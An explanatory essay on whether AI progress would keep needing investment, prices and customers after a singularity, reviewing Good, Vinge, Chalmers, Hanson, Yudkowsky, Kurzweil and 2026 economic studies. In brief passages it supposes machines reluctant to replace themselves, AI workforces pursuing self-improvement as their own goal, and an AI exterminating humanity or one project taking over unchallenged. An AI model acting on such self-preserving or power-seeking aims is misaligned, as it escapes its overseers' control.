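# Would AI Development Continue Without Economic Incentives After a Singularity?

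## What a singularity is, and the ways AI development depends on the economy

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive their own improvement faster than people can follow. In 2026, people still fund AI development. Companies raise money from investors, spend it on chips and researchers, and sell the resulting systems to customers, and competition makes them hurry. Some writers expect this arrangement to stop mattering once AI systems can do AI research themselves, since those systems would have no obvious need for investors. Others think that markets, or something very like them, would continue. These writers disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

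### The word and its uses

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

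Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity", by which he meant a limit on foresight. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, we reach a point "where our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching singularity in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. His definition makes it hard to forecast the economy afterwards. If our models do fail at that point, economists' models fail too, and we have no better grounds for confidently predicting that markets will vanish than that they will survive.

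Economists who model growth use "singularity" more narrowly, to mean that a quantity reaches infinity by a definite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells a toy example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year the model has passed through infinitely many doublings. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something will stop the real process first, so the model at best describes part of it well.

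Many authors treat these senses as the same. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same progression from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. For a question about markets, it matters more who is driving the improvement and whether people can keep up, because infinity is too strict a test and unpredictability is too vague.

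### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A note by METR, an organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, describes how use of the term varies. Some people apply it to any feedback from better models to better research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for machines that do the whole job alone. Ord uses the broad definition and includes cases in which humans still do nearly all the work. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By Anthropic's own measure, its AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human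 supervision by August 2026. People were still doing most of the work.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as the case where AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. The milder meaning is more useful because hardly anyone expects infinite capabilities.

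Automating AI research would not necessarily speed it up, although Good wrote as though machines that could do the research would "unquestionably" bring the explosion. In a laboratory where machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, finding a way to run AI systems twice as efficiently would double the number of machine researchers. But if the easy ideas are used up first, and each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers would need twice as long, and progress would slow with every round. If each doubling took only twice as much work as the last, the pace would stay the same, and if it took less than that, the pace would rise. Which of these happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

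Full automation can also happen without an explosion in the strict sense. Imagined progress could be very fast, with machines doing all the work and each new system improving on the last by any finite amount, but with each round taking at least three months because the new model has to train. (Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take that long or longer.) By any given date, the laboratory would have finished a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, so capability would never reach infinity. This argument is Ord's, and it holds for any minimum round length, however short. Growth could still be enormous, and Chan and colleagues might well call it an explosion. The slowing laboratory has no explosion in either sense, except perhaps for a burst of progress when the machines first take over.

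*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, notes that a feedback loop does not by itself imply any particular pattern of growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to automate research from its actual automation, because firms might keep employing human researchers for some time, either because they are slow to change or because regulation requires it.

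### Compute and the two loops

Compute is the hardware and running time that go into AI. Developers use it to train models, run them, and test research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Researchers raise it by finding better methods, without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability is harder to measure than compute. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score.

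AI can improve through two feedback loops. In the research loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, without anyone buying anything along the way. In the economic loop, better AI brings in more money, which buys more compute and data, which make better AI. The economic loop can run across a national economy or within a single company, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it is plainly already running within companies. The research loop could be much faster, because a laboratory can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas Chan and colleagues point out that hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

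Economists measure the strength of each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its elasticities, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if better AI did nothing for economic output, the economic loop would drop out of the calculation, and the research loop alone would determine whether progress accelerates.

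So the claim is coherent, at least in theory. But the model holds compute constant and does not account for where it came from. Somebody has to buy the computers, pay for the electricity, and eventually replace the chips.

### What the economy does for AI development

Most obviously, AI development depends on the economy for the money to buy its inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. Automating research would reduce spending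 on salaries, but the AI systems doing the work would need chips, so part of the saving would be spent on more compute.

Expected profit provides the motive for AI development, as distinct from the money to fund it. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues find that outside investment pays for most of what the laboratories spend. The pace of development in 2026 therefore depends on what investors expect to earn later. If they stopped expecting a profit, funding could run out even without a technical obstacle. Governments, however, can pay for enormous projects without expecting a profit, as they did with the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

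Being able to improve AI does not give a machine a reason to do it, so the question of motive remains even if machines take over the research. Good (1962) recognized that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger, though this might not work.

Rivalry speeds up AI development. Vinge thought that the advantage from each advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", was so compelling that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect might push rivals into threats or pre-emptive action. Such an arms race could outlive the market for AI products, because military advantage doesn't depend on customers. Conversely,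 a company with a secure monopoly would have money and the hope of profit but could take its time.

AI development also depends on prices and sales as a source of information, and this dependence is the easiest to overlook. When customers pay for one AI product and ignore another, the developer learns which was worth building. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and they think the narrow kind could improve quickly while the broad kind barely improves. A laboratory might mistake this for general progress if it judged itself only by its own research benchmarks, but if it had customers, it would soon learn otherwise from its sales. Sales are a noisy signal, though. A consumer study they cite suggests that people value chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them.

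Costs may also influence which methods researchers look for. Past progress in algorithms has brought most of its gains at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be because growing compute gave researchers every reason to look for methods that suit large training runs and little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of computers, people or machines might search for methods that get more out of small runs, and find them. If this conjecture is right, a change in economic conditions would alter the direction of AI research as well as its speed, and the past decade would be a poor guide to what research could do without growing budgets.

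### What "without the economy" could mean

The claim that AI progress will no longer depend on the economy can mean three things, each requiring different evidence.

| Reading of the claim | What would have to be true | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Progress could continue without growth in spending | Better algorithms make up for the missing growth in compute and data, and there is still enough money to power and replace the machines | Investors, customers and rival companies |
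| Progress could continue without human investors and customers | AI systems, or an owner such as a government, can obtain chips, power and materials by other means and have a reason to spend them on better AI | Trade, prices and competition, among machines or states |
| Progress could continue without trade or competition of any kind | A single authority can direct resources, can tell an improvement from a waste of effort without prices, and wants further improvement with no rival pressing it | Growing use of chips, power and materials |

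The claim about flat spending is the most modest, but how modest depends on what "continue" means. If any progress counts, even the slowing laboratory described earlier continues. Keeping up the present pace is harder, and accelerating is harder still. Progress is also easier with a flat budget than with a fixed stock of computers, because the price of compute falls quickly and the same money buys more each year.

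If AI systems replaced humans as investors and customers, AI development would still depend on the economy as much as before. AI systems could own companies, order chips and sell services to one another, and spending could grow faster than ever. This is usually called a machine economy, in which AI systems and robots carry out production, trade and investment, and people neither work nor are the main customers.

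A world without trade or competition has no investors or customers, human or otherwise. The standard example is a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level with no rival able to challenge it. A singleton could still devote an ever larger share of the world's resources to computing, but it would have no prices to guide its decisions and no competitors pushing it to move faster.

### Where the views divide

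Opinions on what would happen fall into roughly four camps. Some expect progress to detach from the economy, since a machine that uses its intelligence to improve itself doesn't need sales to pay for the next improvement. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the explosion as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking. Others expect AI development to keep needing capital, prices and paying customers, because better algorithms still have to run on machines that cost money. A third camp expects people to drop out while machines continue to compete. Good warned in 1962 that several such machines might come into conflict. The fourth camp holds that whoever was in control would decide whether progress continued, slowed or stopped. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

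## The view that self-improving AI would need no markets

Writers who expect AI progress to detach from the economy usually say little about markets. They argue about research. Companies have to pay people to improve AI, and if machines could do the same work on computers the companies already own, those payments might stop mattering. Good sketched the idea in a paragraph, and later writers filled in steps that he had skipped. The strongest version of the argument takes something from several of them:

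1. Research is what limits AI progress. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both.
2. AI systems will come to do the research. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects them to automate it from end to end. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.
3. Each gain makes the next at least as easy. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this assumption carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).
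4. Existing hardware leaves room for large gains. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that computers might be plentiful by the time anyone worked out how to write the software.
5. The AI system, or whoever operates it, has a standing reason to continue. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball predicted automated workforces whose only objective would be to make themselves smarter.

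Anyone who grants all five should expect AI to keep improving for some time even if nobody bought another chip.

### Machines as researchers

AI research depends heavily on skilled people. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) describes painstaking work in which researchers adjust settings, run thousands of tests and look for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, thinks that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits". Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure such people from its rivals. Bonuses that large show that good researchers are scarce, but laboratories also pay heavily for the chips on which they test ideas, so researchers are not the only scarce resource.

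Clark cites the length of the tasks AI systems can finish as evidence that they will take over research. In 2022, they could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. Much of a researcher's work comes in pieces of a few hours, so AI systems could in principle already do a lot of it. But these figures are based on a success rate of only 50%, so someone would still need to supervise the systems' work.

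People also still choose which ideas are worth trying. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many forecasters regard this "research taste" as the main thing machines lack, and he expects the other missing abilities to follow once machines have it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast a superhuman AI researcher around 2030. In November 2026 he moved his median to 2027, largely because of a METR report on the pace of work inside Anthropic.

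If machines did reach that level, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of them. Nobody knows how much this would speed up research. Transformer cites a study based on interviews with AI researchers that estimated a speed-up of two to twenty times. Davidson has suggested that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year.

### Whether each gain makes the next as easy

Chalmers assumed that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the first machine. If each gain is instead half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines keep improving forever but never become even 25% more capable than the first. The argument depends mostly on which of these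 cases is closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence on whether better minds get steeply harder to produce. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains for millions of years, and the later improvements don't seem to have taken vastly longer than the earlier ones, as they should have if the difficulty rose steeply. He recognized that this sample might mislead us, because creatures who can ask the question exist only where the process succeeded. What is hard for natural selection also differs from what is hard for an engineer. AI research provides more direct evidence, which is less encouraging. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

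The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a different objection to Chalmers. Mathematicians widely believe that some problems have no efficient solution, however clever the computer is. Muehlhauser and Salamon agree about the mathematics but don't think it matters here. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and it could do that while leaving many problems unsolved. I think they are right, since people manage without efficient solutions to those problems too.

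Muehlhauser and Salamon expected spare hardware because they imagined the software arriving late. If computers kept getting cheaper before anyone wrote the crucial program, whoever wrote it could run many copies at once. AI companies in 2026 were buying chips as fast as they could, so any room for improvement is more likely to lie in inefficient software than in idle machines. There is some reason to think such inefficiency exists. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did in 2017. If he is right, existing computers could have done much more during those two years with a better algorithm. Vinge gives this part of the argument little support, because he thought that three of the four routes he described to superhuman intelligence depended largely on better hardware.

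### What Chalmers thought could stop it

Chalmers qualified his argument with "absent defeaters" and divided the possible defeaters into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent self-improvement from building on itself. Intelligence might have a ceiling, people might never build a machine good enough to start the process, or the gains might shrink as they do in the example above. With a correlation obstacle, machines would get better at designing machines without getting better at much else. Manifestation obstacles would leave an ability unused because nobody wanted to use it, somebody prevented its use, a disaster occurred or resources ran out.

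Money falls under resources, which Chalmers discussed only briefly. He observed that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something they need, such as energy. But he thought that the available energy might last for many generations of machines, that the machines would probably find ways to exploit more, and that something similar applied to finance. In effect, he guessed that intelligent machines would be good at getting what they need. That doesn't explain how they would come to own anything, or why anyone would sell to them. Chalmers did consider manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three groups, so he would not have been surprised if the argument failed over motives or resources.

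### Incentives before and after the threshold

Vinge relied on economic and military incentives to explain why anyone would build a superhuman machine in the first place. He called the singularity an inevitable consequence of "the humans' natural competitiveness" and the possibilities inherent in technology. Without that competition, he would have had much less reason to expect the singularity.

Competition matters much less in Vinge's account of what happens next. He wrote that progress would be far more rapid once something more intelligent than people drove it, and he saw "no reason" why it would not produce even more intelligent entities in even less time. He compared the change to the difference between animals, which adapt little faster than natural selection allows, and people, who can try things out in their heads. The comparison explains how superhuman machines could progress so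 quickly, but not why they would want to, which was Good's worry about selfish machines.

Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early because he believed humanity's survival depended on it, not for commercial reasons. Survival is a reason to build the first one, and perhaps to stop there if it did what people needed.

Ball's automated workforces would have a motive to continue AI development, since their only objective would be to improve themselves. But AI companies would have given them that objective for commercial reasons. As Transformer notes, whoever automates research first stands to gain a decisive advantage. The systems could keep pursuing the objective after those reasons disappeared, but the companies could also decide to change it, and while they pay for the electricity they have some means of enforcing that decision. The motive would depend less on the companies if AI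 systems came to want self-improvement for themselves, as some theorists expect.

### Technology with its own logic

The idea that technology drives itself is older than the debate about AI. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that technology had begun to grow almost without decisive human intervention, a process he called self-augmentation. In his account, a discovery in one field opens possibilities in others, and each new technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve. He concluded that technical progress was irreversible and tended to compound. He also thought it useless to blame capitalism for the modern world, which he believed the machine had created.

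Ellul's account of technology resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but in Ellul's account technology still depends on people. It advances because huge numbers of them, in every profession, assume that technical progress is good and contribute a little to it. None of them chooses the overall direction, yet if they all stopped working, progress would stop too. Good's claim that a machine could do the work by itself is much stronger than Ellul's claim that nobody is in charge, and it would need different evidence.

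The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technology they have. A large technical system might control its own markets, influence the agencies that regulate it, and promote the needs it serves. If AI development went this way, companies would still depend on sales to customers and funding from investors, but what customers wanted would have little effect on what got built.

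### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) is the most recent argument that machines will take over AI research and greatly accelerate it. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had previously thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November 2026 he expected it by 2030.

Patel observes that AI has advanced fastest in fields where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times. Mathematics is his main example. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. Patel thinks AI research can be checked in much the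 same way, because a laboratory can train a model with a new method and measure whether it does better.

Ord has cautioned that although AI systems are automating proof, there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable for the ideas it leads to. AI laboratories mostly want to know which methods work, so they would benefit much more from trying huge numbers of unglamorous ideas than mathematicians do from working through random conjectures.

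Patel says AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and don't need nights or weekends off. He estimates that each automated researcher would therefore do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

He also cites evidence that the acceleration has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog Noahpinion that the report relies on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But training compute was still growing, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

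Critics questioned whether AI research is so easy to check. Cindy Wu objected that improving a score is easy and that most of the work is defining one that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests several measures that he thinks would be hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that good methods tend to be useful beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

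Patel also describes an experiment with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This supports the case for doing without markets, because a laboratory that can improve its own data has less need to buy it. But the study covered only the first stage of training and used public datasets.

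It also cost up to about $100,000 in computing, by Patel's rough estimate. Checking a formal proof takes very little computing, but testing a training method requires training models. Machines could therefore have many ideas about AI and still have to wait for the chips to test them.

### What follows if the premises are true

If all five premises are true, AI progress could continue without growth in spending, and it might well accelerate for as long as better software could get more out of the same computers. But an ordinary company with shareholders and customers could still be paying for the power and replacement chips.

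AI could do without human investors and customers altogether only if the machines or their owner had another way to get chips and power, and the premises don't show that they would. Chalmers's guess that intelligent machines would find resources for themselves might supply the missing premise, but it needs its own evidence.

Self-improving AI would not necessarily end trade and competition. Yudkowsky distinguished a local intelligence explosion, in which one project improves largely by its own efforts, from one spread across many projects. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued against the local version. If a local explosion did happen, the leading project might get so far ahead that it had no competitors and no need to trade, which would leave it free to stop developing its AI.

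## The view that progress would still need capital, prices and customers

Hanson's objection to a local intelligence explosion is also the fullest argument that AI development would still need an economy. He thinks innovation depends on huge numbers of people and firms making small improvements, often just by using things. A machine improving itself in a data centre would have to do without nearly all of those people and firms. Other writers reach similar conclusions by arguing from the role of investment, prices or sales. Their arguments can fail separately, since AI development could, for example, need capital but not customers.

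### Many small gains

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argued that a tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one makes the whole tractor only slightly better, and repeating the improvement helps less each time. Most gains come from the people who build and use a thing, not from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so Hanson expected it to improve most smoothly of all. He noted that growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003 and that no single technology changed it much.

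Hanson still expects growth to speed up sharply if machines come to do most mental work, even if they are no smarter than people. He counts the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry as earlier singularities, each of which made growth 60 to 250 times faster. World output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial one. He expects that after a similar jump, the economy would double within a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.) Firms could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of those workers would fall with the cost of computing.

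Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected explosive change but disagreed about where it would happen. They debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008 and met to debate it again in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", by which he meant one over weeks or hours. In his closing statement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he added that his core argument did not depend on that speed and would still hold if the explosion took two years.

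In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson traces the disagreement to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking are. If one team found a big insight and built a machine around it, the machine might find the next one sooner than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself, and continue until it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows. But no team would get far enough ahead for this to happen if powerful insights are rare and most progress comes in small pieces.

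Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from biology. People are closely related to chimpanzees, yet only people do science and dominate the planet, so a modest change in brain design might make an enormous difference. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture. Language let people accurately pass on what they had learned, and culture brings large benefits only once there is enough of it. He thought most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. He saw the success of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, as the result of combining many small contributions.

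Hanson's picture fits much of what has happened since. Language models have improved largely through more compute, better data and engineering. The transformer is a counterexample, because it was a fairly simple idea that changed the whole field. Small insights also would not necessarily rule out a runaway leader. A reader of Hanson's post suggested that the first machine to surpass the best human researcher might produce 10 or 100 times as many insights a week, which could add up to a large lead. Hanson's case therefore depends less on the size of the insights than on their source, because a machine that got them from laboratory experiments would mostly need compute rather than users.

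Hanson warned in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that people who write about the future underestimate this kind of dependence. He suggested that they unconsciously imagine future societies as like the small, largely self-sufficient tribes in which humans evolved, and forget how much modern wealth depends on specialization and trade. AI laboratories also rely on other companies for chips and power.

Hanson had also argued a year earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), that capital would matter more in a singularity than it does now. He wrote that human impatience limits growth in ordinary times, because people want a return before they will put off spending. In a fast-growth economy, returns would be so high that people would invest everything they could, and growth would be limited only by the world's total wealth.

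### Competition and accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gives competition an even larger role. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In a 2001 essay on the law, he named economic pressure from market competition as the main force behind technological progress. Companies have to improve their products to survive, and they use the latest technology to do so. But Kurzweil also traces the law back through biological evolution, which involved competition but no markets. If he is right about evolution, accelerating returns don't strictly require an economy.

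Kurzweil's economic forecasts have done badly. He wrote in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this with actual growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, near the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

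Kurzweil's defence is that economic statistics miss most of the value of free digital services. He estimates that social media brought in about $36 billion a year in American advertising while giving users more than $1 trillion in benefits, if their time is worth what they could have earned. He may be right that the statistics miss a lot, but this is an awkward defence for someone who thinks markets drive progress, because a company can't fund further research with benefits it gives away. FAI adds that companies could capture more of the value by charging each customer a different price.

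### Who pays for AI in 2026

AI development in 2026 looks much as Hanson and Kurzweil would expect, with enormous investment and fierce competition. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats this kind of growth as proof that people buy gains in capability rather than machines generating them. But companies might also spend more because they expect each dollar to achieve more.

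AI laboratories depend mostly on outside investment, so a better model helps its developer both by increasing sales and by attracting investors. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the two effects together, as the extra budget a laboratory gains from a given improvement in capability, but nobody has published good figures for this. They particularly want to know how much a better model lowers the cost of raising money through shares or debt.

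Business customers have so far seen little benefit from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Investors presumably expect much larger gains.

The economy could still make the difference between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI progress accelerates without outside help if three numbers add up to more than 1:

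- the strength of the research loop;
- the strength of the route through training, in which better AI raises output and the proceeds buy more training compute and data;
- the strength of the route through research spending, in which the proceeds buy more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the research loop contributes 0.6, training 0.3 and research spending 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If sales and investment stopped responding to better AI, only the 0.6 would remain, and progress would slow down. In this example, acceleration depends on the economy even if machines do all the research, though an observer inside the laboratory might not notice.

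Because AI relies on this spending, people who have no interest in funding AI can also hold back its development. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues put cancellations over three years at $85 billion. They also mention that the economy may not grow fast enough to support ever larger AI budgets.

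### When investors expect a singularity

Investors who expect a singularity face the risk that it will make their winnings worthless. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), James Miller imagined a company whose AI could earn trillions for its shareholders but might also destroy the value of money. For example, the AI might exterminate humanity, or whoever held power afterwards might redistribute wealth without regard to existing property rights. Shares would be useless in such a world, so their price reflects only the outcomes in which money keeps its value.

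Investors have less reason to fund a company for profit when more of its possible successes would make money worthless. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of an ordinary success that makes its shareholders rich, a 10% chance of a success so complete that money becomes worthless, and an 80% chance of failure. It has a 20% chance of building what it set out to build. But its shareholders care only about the 90% of cases in which money survives, and they get rich in just one in nine of those.

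Miller was more concerned that such a company might skip precautions everyone else would want it to take, because its shareholders would have no financial reason to care whether the world without money was wonderful or terrible.

In a published comment, Hanson accepted Miller's logic but thought it extreme to assume that one public company would develop an entire AI system in one go and remake the world overnight. He also thought a private company more likely to attempt such a project. By his figures, about 83% of private firms are run by a controlling shareholder, who could take into account the possibility of a world without money. A shareholder who wanted power, or a cure for ageing, might fund the project even if shares were about to become worthless.

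The prospect of a singularity has not kept investors away from AI in 2026. Perhaps they don't expect one, or they expect their property to survive it. Miller's argument would matter more if investors came to believe that a singularity was close and that their property would not survive it.

### What happened in the AI winters

AI research has lost funding before, in periods known as AI winters, and governments were the first to withdraw. In 1966, a committee advising American agencies reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the agencies cut most of their funding for it. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the cuts that followed left only a few British universities doing much AI research. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was under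 pressure from Congress to support work with direct military uses, and it let its speech understanding programme end in 1976.

Businesses played a larger part in the next AI winter. In the 1980s, they bought expert systems (programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists) and expensive computers designed to run them. As cheaper general-purpose machines caught up, the market for those computers collapsed in 1987, and many companies that sold them failed. DARPA cut its spending on AI at about the same time.

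*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models mathematically how too much investment can cause a crash by itself. In the model, investment increases supply, and firms invest more when they find buyers, but satisfied buyers take time to want more. If investment responds only weakly to sales, supply dies out. If the response is moderate, the market settles down, but above a critical level it goes through endless booms and busts. Linking several technologies lowers that critical level and makes the crashes irregular, until demand eventually collapses. Roman and Bertolotti see similarities with the 1980s, although they recognize that past AI winters also had intellectual causes. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate these patterns, not to match the AI industry, so the model can't be used to predict whether another winter is coming.

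AI research continued through both winters on less money. The US Air Force used a commercial translation program, Systran, from 1970, four years after the committee's report. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. A few years later, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten digits.

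Chips kept improving too, because people wanted computers for other reasons. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in deep learning, on two graphics cards made for video games. AI researchers had survived the winters partly because gamers and office workers were paying for better hardware. A winter that began in 2026 would do more harm to hardware progress, because AI companies are now among the chip industry's most important customers.

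### Progress without profit

Rivalry replaced profit as the motive for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years because the United States was at war and feared that Germany would build one first. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for a fee of one dollar. The project still needed enormous resources, including thousands of tonnes of silver that it borrowed from the US Treasury to wind its magnets when copper ran short. Apollo also had a rival, the Soviet Union, and a goal that everyone could recognize. Once astronauts had reached the Moon, political support faded, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and nobody went back for decades.

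A government that paid for AI in this way would have to take the resources from other uses, and it might stop once it had what it wanted.

In open science, researchers publish partly to win recognition, and anyone can then build on their results without paying. The physics laboratory CERN gave away the technology of the World Wide Web in 1993, and volunteers wrote much of the early Linux operating system. The transformer spread the same way after Google researchers published it. Scientists can share ideas like this without prices, but someone still has to pay for salaries and equipment. Governments funded CERN, and Google paid its researchers with money from advertising.

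The Hungarian economist János Kornai compared innovation under capitalism and socialism in *Dynamism, Rivalry, and the Surplus Economy* (2014). He listed dozens of breakthrough products that had appeared since the Russian Revolution and found that only one, synthetic rubber, was first introduced in a socialist country. Kornai blamed the socialist system rather than a lack of talented scientists. An inventor whose superiors rejected an idea had nowhere else to go for money. Managers gained little by taking risks, and because of chronic shortages they could sell whatever they already made. He regarded military technology as an exception, since the Soviet leadership gave it priority and had to keep up with the United States.

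The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the capitalist countries were mostly richer to begin with and a list of successful products favours countries whose companies have to find buyers. Still, the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit but failed to produce a steady stream of useful civilian inventions. Central direction seems to work much better when people already know what they are trying to build. AI research has some targets of that kind, such as higher scores on a maths test, but researchers also have to discover which abilities are worth having.

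### Whether scarcity would keep prices alive

Prices might outlast human workers and customers, because energy, materials and computing would still be limited at any moment, however much a singularity increased production. If many parties owned some of these resources and wanted different things, they could gain by trading. For example, a machine with spare power and too few chips could trade with one that had spare chips and too little power. The rate at which they exchanged power for chips would be a price, even if no person saw it.

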